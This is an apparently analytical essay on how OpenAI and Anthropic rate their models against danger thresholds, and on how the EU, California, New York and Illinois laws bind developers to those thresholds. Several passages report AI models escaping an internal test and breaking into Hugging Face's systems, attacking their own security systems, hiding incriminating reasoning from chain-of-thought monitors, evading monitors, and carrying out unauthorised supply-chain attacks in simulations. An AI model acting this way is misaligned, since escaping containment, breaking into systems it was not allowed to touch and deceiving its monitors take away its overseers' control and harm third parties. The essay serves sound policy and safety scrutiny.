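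The August report is evidence against a large immediate effect from dropping the commitment to pause. Anthropic had dropped it almost six months earlier, yet still placed itself below the threshold and told the public less about its doubts than it told METR. Concerns about its reputation, competitors and government attention could have made it cautious about announcing a doubling, even with no burdensome duty attached. It may also simply have believed its central estimate.

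The looser link between ratings and obligations may have helped Anthropic to be candid, particularly in the private report, but the sequence of ratings is weak evidence that it did. Assessing the same models under both the old and new policies would provide better evidence. Anthropic could, for example, say whether its current models would have reached AI R&D-4. When it last rated a model against that threshold, it expected models to cross it soon. It could also publish any draft ratings from before February 2026, which would show whether its staff had privately rated models higher when a high rating could still have led to a pause.

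## OpenAI's High and Critical cybersecurity ratings, 2026

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, OpenAI still had a similar one. Its policy said that if a model reached Critical, the top level of danger, the company would halt further development until it had worked out suitable safeguards. On 1 September OpenAI gave that rating to Astra, a model it had built and wanted to sell. This case counts partly against the idea that costly obligations push ratings down, because OpenAI chose the higher rating even though the obligation would fall on OpenAI itself. But it released Astra two days later, so the obligation may have been less demanding than its wording suggests.

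### The two levels of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It covers only abilities that could lead to "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

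Before OpenAI releases a model, its staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores the company chose in advance as warning signs. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask experts to investigate further. The group recommends whether to treat the model as having crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. It weighs all the evidence and doesn't have to follow the scores. OpenAI's top management makes the final decisions, and a board committee oversees them. Outside experts can advise but have no vote.

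For cybersecurity, the levels and obligations are roughly as follows.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal |
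| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, protect against misuse before release, and protect against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

A model has to meet only one of the two conditions for a level. The framework's appendix illustrates the safeguards that High requires, but in 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Another passage states the Critical obligation more mildly, requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development without mentioning a halt.

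The April 2025 revision also dropped two lower levels, "low" and "medium", because they played no practical part in OpenAI's decisions. It removed persuasion, such as the use of AI for political manipulation, from the list of tracked abilities. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations. It reasoned that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. That is plausible, but the change also means that no model can receive a High rating for persuasion.

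A further clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The adjustment would change the obligations but not the rating, and OpenAI would decide whether the conditions were met. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

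A critical post on the forum GreaterWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one "extremely high". It added that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates anything, which the wording of High could fail to cover.

### The High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had treated as High for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

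OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding useful flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It used one test for each skill. A model that failed any of the tests was very unlikely to qualify as High. Passing all three did not prove that a model had reached that level, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders to notice an attack. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

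OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and its successor scored only slightly higher on the consistency test. The test uses real flaws in web applications, and the older model succeeded 87% of the time and the newer one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so if both models made 102 attempts, the difference was about three successes. A company that wanted to avoid a High rating could have dismissed this difference as noise.

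However, the High rating was not very burdensome by then. OpenAI had already said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. Its models' scores on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, so it had good reason to prepare. Anthropic's precautionary move to ASL-3 in May 2025 was similarly manageable.

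### The dispute over a missing safeguard

Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguard that a High rating required. This safeguard is meant to catch a model that deceives people or sabotages their work on its own initiative. A violation could have exposed OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines under SB 53, a new California law that makes large developers follow their published safety policies, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

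OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and argued that the safeguard applied only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

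The framework's text partly supports both sides. It lists the risks of a High model in one column and the required safeguards in the next. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the risks column, in a description of how a model might escape OpenAI's own controls. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a safeguard isn't needed when the risk it addresses is absent, but anyone who read only the list of requirements would have agreed with the Midas Project.

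OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the model's rating and its autonomy. It rated the model High because it could not rule out that level, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had not seen enough evidence of autonomy. The company admitted to Nolan that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. If it had judged autonomy by the precautionary standard it used for the rating, it would probably have needed the safeguard. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy when an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

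This is the clearest example of OpenAI accepting a level and then interpreting its requirements narrowly. It does not establish a motive, since the company might have read its policy the same way if the safeguard had imposed no burden. California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating.

### Calls for a Critical rating after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

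OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that several outside experts thought the breach showed that OpenAI's models had reached Critical. Calvin said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading would support this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the breach did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

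Johnston acknowledged room for dispute. The first Critical condition requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the breach may not have included the most serious kind, which gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. The second condition refers to "hardened" targets without specifying how well defended they must be.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether either model had met the Critical level. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Returning to the February dispute, Johnston said the models had apparently worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could no longer use a lack of autonomy to explain missing safeguards.

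### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI itself first mentioned Critical in connection with Astra, a model then in development that had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company wrote that its staff had concluded the previous night that they could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra.

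OpenAI said it was tightening security around Astra and pausing internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also extended automated monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training, and planned to let government agencies and some safety organisations test it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the slowdown.

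OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other projects involving Astra, but smaller-scale training continued.

OpenAI said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays". It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Alerts about serious security breaches now go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development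 over safety, and that work on its products and other research continued during the pause.

It is hard to tell how much of this burden came from the rating. In its September account, OpenAI dated the two-week pause from the Hugging Face incident, so it might have stopped that training even if Astra had clearly been below Critical. Other measures were directly connected to the rating. From 7 August, for example, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools, but it required this only in training and testing for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol.

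On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Outside the benchmarks, experts watched it find new weaknesses in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and combine them into complete attacks.

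These results left some room for a lower rating. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, and the expert assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside tester Irregular reported that Astra's success rate on challenges involving real software and hardware was 63% on easy tasks and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any of the "Elite" tasks, the most difficult group. A company intent on avoiding the Critical rating could have cited such gaps and asked for more tests.

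### The safeguards and the release

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, saying the safeguards reduced the risk enough for the framework to allow release. The safeguards had to address both people who might use Astra for attacks and harmful actions Astra might take without being asked.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would still have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including automated filters and a programme for detecting misuse after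 the fact, so the refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the protection is adequate.

OpenAI had also built a test, based on the Hugging Face breach, that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems while they were supposed to be solving a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI said that Astra was nevertheless less likely to break safety restrictions in the first place.

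The UK government's AI Security Institute published a finding on 28 September that complicates this claim. In its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software others rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models. The two organisations tested different situations, so both results can be correct. But OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date and counted that alignment among its safeguards. The institute's result suggests that the improvement did not extend to every kind of harmful action.

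### The AI Security Institute's test of the rating

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, provides the best second measurement of Astra's hacking ability. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built. According to the institute's abstract, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design went through a security review and contains no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to the institute, the results show that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April, when a model first completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

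*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. If the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

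The test is a limited check on the rating. A setup error gave the model a head start, nobody was defending the network, and the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Switching them off was appropriate for measuring ability, but the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do with the public version. The lack of defenders is a bigger problem because OpenAI wrote in February that a simulated network without active defences does not represent a hardened target. By that standard, Zero Energy is strong evidence that Astra can plan and carry out a complete attack, but it doesn't quite establish that the model meets the second Critical condition.

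The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol supports OpenAI's decision to rate that model High rather than Critical, despite the July breach. But the institute's published comparison did not cover the unreleased model that took part in the breach.

### Whether the pressure failed, delayed the rating or moved

One possible explanation is that the obligations attached to a Critical rating did not influence OpenAI's assessment. The company published its doubts about Astra a day after forming them, applied stricter controls before it was sure, and then confirmed the rating although the definition left room to argue against it. The UK results suggest that the assessment was sound. Confirming the rating is better evidence of candour than Anthropic's precautionary rating in May 2025, because a Critical rating came with a pledge to halt.

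However, the breach had given OpenAI more to lose from a low rating. Outside experts were already asking in public why its models were not rated Critical. If Astra had later caused serious damage with only a High rating, the company would have faced far more criticism than a year earlier. In the decision model, this is a larger penalty, *F*. A Critical rating also tells customers that a model is unusually powerful, which could have benefited OpenAI. Candour in these circumstances does not show how the company would rate a model without close outside scrutiny.

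OpenAI may instead have delayed the rating because of the costly obligations attached to it. Any such delay must have come before 7 August, because OpenAI began applying stricter controls that day and gained little by waiting until September to confirm the level. The main reason to suspect a delay is the unreleased model from the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so the unreleased model had not received that rating, and OpenAI did not explain why in its August and September announcements. It may have tested the model thoroughly and found that it fell short of Critical. Publishing any such results would help settle the question. Without them, a delay is possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

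Other evidence suggests that the pressure fell on the obligation instead of the rating. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but OpenAI never reported a complete halt. On 18 August, while it was still defining its new security requirements, it said that some training and testing of Astra already met them and that smaller-scale work was continuing. It restarted its largest paused run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but it did not.

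OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It pledged to halt only until it had "specified" the safeguards, not until it had proved that they worked, and on 7 August it listed stricter controls and paused whatever did not meet them. It was also not yet sure that the pledge applied, because it had not determined that Astra was Critical, only that it could not rule this out. The milder passage in the framework supports this approach, since it requires adequate safeguards during development but not a halt. A total halt might also have delayed the tests and safety work that Astra needed. OpenAI gave that work priority when it moved projects to the more secure systems.

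OpenAI's interpretation made the obligation much easier to meet. A literal halt could have lasted for months while the company wrote and published a general standard for Critical models. Instead, the release came 27 days after the first announcement, and the company had to add monitoring, do extra engineering work and delay some training. Anthropic, by contrast, removed its heaviest obligations before giving any model a rating that would have triggered them. Both companies assigned demanding levels when they could meet the requirements fairly quickly. This fits the theory that the burden of obligations influences ratings, but it would also happen if companies were good at preparing for dangers they foresaw.

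The framework also requires a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the cost of delay bears on that judgement too. Once OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, it could release the model only by concluding that its protections were good enough. The same Safety Advisory Group and management make both decisions. The UK institute's test supports the capability rating. Because the safeguards were switched off, the test did not assess whether they were adequate, which was the judgement that allowed OpenAI to sell the model.

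### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together and to reflect what future models can do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way. In a document from May, OpenAI (2026) had explained how its practices fit new legal requirements and said that the framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

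OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, detailed arguments like those the aviation and nuclear industries use to show that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives an overview of OpenAI's safeguards from research to release.

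OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December 2026, so the 2025 definition of Critical still stands. OpenAI repeated both of the definition's conditions almost word for word when it rated Astra. The rewrite will have to specify a Critical standard to give the pledge to halt a clear end point. OpenAI might instead drop the pledge, as Anthropic did, and justify this by saying that it has now developed a Critical model without a complete stop. That would make the policy match what the company did in August, but it would remove the rule for a future model that reaches Critical in an area where OpenAI has no safeguards ready.

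## Laws that bind AI developers to thresholds

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, judged whether Astra met it and interpreted the duty that followed. Legislators have begun to limit this freedom with two kinds of legal trigger. One is a measurable quantity, such as the computing used to train a model or the developer's annual revenue. The other is the developer's own judgement, under laws that require it to publish a safety framework containing its own danger thresholds and penalise it for breaking that framework.

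### What the four laws require

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce that risk. Under *Article 52*, also from the European Commission, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides whether it is.

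California's SB 53 combines both kinds of trigger. The law, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define dangerous capabilities, test for them and apply safeguards.

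New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy both numerical tests and most of the duties in California's law.

| Law | Who decides that the trigger is met | Main duties | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer notifies, Commission decides | Notification, risk assessment, safeguards | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
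| California SB 53 | Developer, subject to a lawsuit by the attorney general | Framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer, subject to a lawsuit by the attorney general | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus registration | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
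| Illinois Act | Developer, subject to a lawsuit by the attorney general | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Registration in January 2027, framework and audits in January 2028 |

The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But they leave each developer to decide which abilities would create that risk and what to do when a model has them. A company that promises to halt at a certain level therefore creates a much heavier legal duty for itself than a competitor that promises only to "consider further safeguards".

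### Counting computing power

A count of operations leaves less room for argument than a judgement about whether a browser is "hardened". According to recital 112 of the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, developers can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold, because they have to plan and allocate computing power in advance. This makes it hard to delay assigning the level by asking for more tests.

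However, a developer can design a model to stay below a threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes six operations per parameter (or weight) for each token (piece of text) it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over, though the two versions would probably be almost equally capable.

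Staying below the threshold usually means having a weaker model, because more training usually makes a model better. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, July 2025) reported that the EU threshold captured every frontier model, so a company that stayed below it then would have given up competing at the top. A company is more tempted to stay below the threshold if its model would only just cross it. A cluster of new models trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations would be suspicious, like the Gujarat smoke readings just below the legal limit. Outsiders would need reliable figures to notice such a cluster, and developers count the operations themselves.

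A more basic problem is that computing power is only a rough guide to danger. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) argued that more efficient training, distillation (training a small model on the output of a larger one) and reinforcement learning were undermining the EU threshold. California's definition partly deals with reinforcement learning by counting it and other later training towards the total. It does not mention the computing used to train the larger model in distillation.

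Efficiency gains also make a fixed threshold less protective over time. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model well below the American threshold.

The EU has a better remedy for this than the states do. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, and it must amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. In California, only the legislature can change the law. The Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

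Legislators use revenue to spare small companies the cost of compliance, although it does not measure danger. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding the rules by putting its models in a subsidiary. A well-funded start-up with few customers could still train a very powerful model without having to publish a framework. It would have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the civil penalties for breaking those rules apply only to large frontier developers. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

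### Thresholds that developers write

A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to write one that is hard to break. It can set its thresholds very high, describe them vaguely or commit to doing little once a model reaches them. None of this requires anyone to misjudge a model, so the eventual rating could be honest.

Companies' changes to their frameworks since 2025 are some evidence of a legal motive, but not proof. Anthropic's revision of February 2026 came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but Karnofsky had been arguing for it since before the bill became law. Williams and Freund write that the revision also removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy without explaining why. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The revision widened the policy in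 one respect, by adding a category for sabotage by AI models.

Both companies have also separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose. OpenAI said that its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". If only the legal document is enforceable, a company could break its voluntary policy without breaking the law. But SB 53 might also cover the voluntary policies, because it defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

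A good argument for having two documents is that companies would probably make fewer voluntary promises if every one carried a fine. The legal document can also be broader than the voluntary one. OpenAI's legal document covers harmful manipulation, for example, although the company had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Since OpenAI wrote the legal document partly to satisfy the EU's rules, outside requirements may have brought back a risk that the company had chosen not to track.

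Ambiguous wording is harder for these laws to address. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended itself by calling its framework's wording ambiguous. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to thresholds but sets no minimum level of precision. New York's law requires a description "in detail", which gives regulators there slightly more basis for challenging vague wording.

The EU tries to limit last-minute changes to risk thresholds through the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code's chairs explain in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that it is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Most of the relevant developers have signed it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers choose how much risk they will accept but must define measurable levels in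 advance. They are supposed to release a model only if all its systemic risks are acceptable by those criteria. This makes it harder to change the criteria when a finished model is waiting for release, but a company can still set lenient ones at the start.

California allows a company to change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore narrow a safeguard days before releasing the model that requires it, as Anthropic did in May 2025, and publish the justification three weeks after the release.

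### Fines and the cost of delay

The American fines are small compared with the revenue of the companies they apply to. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to qualify as large, a $1 million fine equals roughly 18 hours of revenue. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days of revenue.

A developer that delays a model loses only part of its revenue for that period, because customers keep paying for older models. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year and a month's delay would cost it 5% of that month's revenue, or about $83 million. Releasing the model on time would be far cheaper, even if the developer were certain to pay a $1 million fine. The EU's maximum fine for this developer would be $600 million, so a chance of about 14% of paying it would make the delay worthwhile.

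Earlier versions of the California and New York laws allowed larger fines. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. An earlier version of New York's law, in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), also allowed up to $10 million. In this example, even a $10 million fine would have been much less than the cost of delay.

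The comparison leaves out several things. The state fines apply to each violation, so a prosecutor might be able to count several, and a lawsuit would also damage the company's reputation. The EU's maximum is for serious cases, and the European Commission must keep fines proportionate. But it can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, which could cost a developer much more than a fine. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained those powers, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

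### Misleading statements, incidents and whistleblowers

None of the state laws directly punishes a developer for rating a model too low. A developer breaks the law if it departs from its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The rule on false or misleading statements could discourage selective reporting, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's public claim in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of research would probably qualify for the exemption, since it matched the company's central estimate. The exemption rightly protects honest mistakes, but it also protects a company that chooses the more convenient of two defensible readings.

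Incident reports could reveal a rating that was too low, but the definition of an incident is another threshold, and the developer applies it first. Most categories of incident in the state laws require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. If a model breaks into another company's systems without causing such harm, its developer may have to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increased catastrophic risk by doing so. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to steer the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

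New York's deadline is shorter and can also start earlier. The 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the report simply by putting off that conclusion.

Whistleblowers may offer a better chance of finding out what a company knew. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. An outside tip exposed the manipulation at Hamaoka, so protecting people who go directly to the authorities could matter a great deal.

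California's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. The state removed contractors from the bill, although a contractor's records exposed the selection of earthquake waves at the Hamaoka nuclear plant. New York's law has no whistleblower section. The EU's AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers.

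### Independent audits in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such mandate in the United States. New York nearly adopted one earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a version of the RAISE Act that required annual audits, but the final law does not require them.

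The Illinois auditor must have access to unredacted documents, but the company can restrict note-taking and make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises. The auditor must write a report on whether the company has substantially complied with the rules, including any material departures from them. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

The audit mainly checks compliance, so it may not provide a second measurement of the hazard. For example, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic followed its procedure and recorded the results of its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 without asking whether the survey was a good way to rule out a dangerous ability. The audit also covers the ban on misleading statements, which gives a determined auditor a reason to look further.

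The law forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. It also makes auditors disclose conflicts of interest. These rules closely match the recommendations in *Frontier AI Auditing*. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else the next year. Gujarat's factories had the same power before the trial, even though the state limited how long they could keep one auditor, and Illinois sets no such limit.

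Illinois could copy more of the Gujarat reform without creating a new source of money. It already plans to charge large developers proportional shares of the cost of running the law. It could collect audit fees in the same way, assign the auditors itself and pay them from the pooled fees, much as *Outsider Oversight* proposed for AI in 2022. The difficulty would be finding enough auditors.

Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show that some outsiders can judge technical claims, but a handful of such groups could not easily serve every developer. Governments have limited capacity too. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement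 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The shortage is partly due to low demand, which a legal requirement should increase. The market will still be small. Only 12 companies had adopted such frameworks by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund, and some of them may not meet the Illinois tests. An auditor with three clients paying similar fees would lose a third of its business if one left, so it would have more reason to be lenient than a Gujarat auditor with dozens of factories to choose from.
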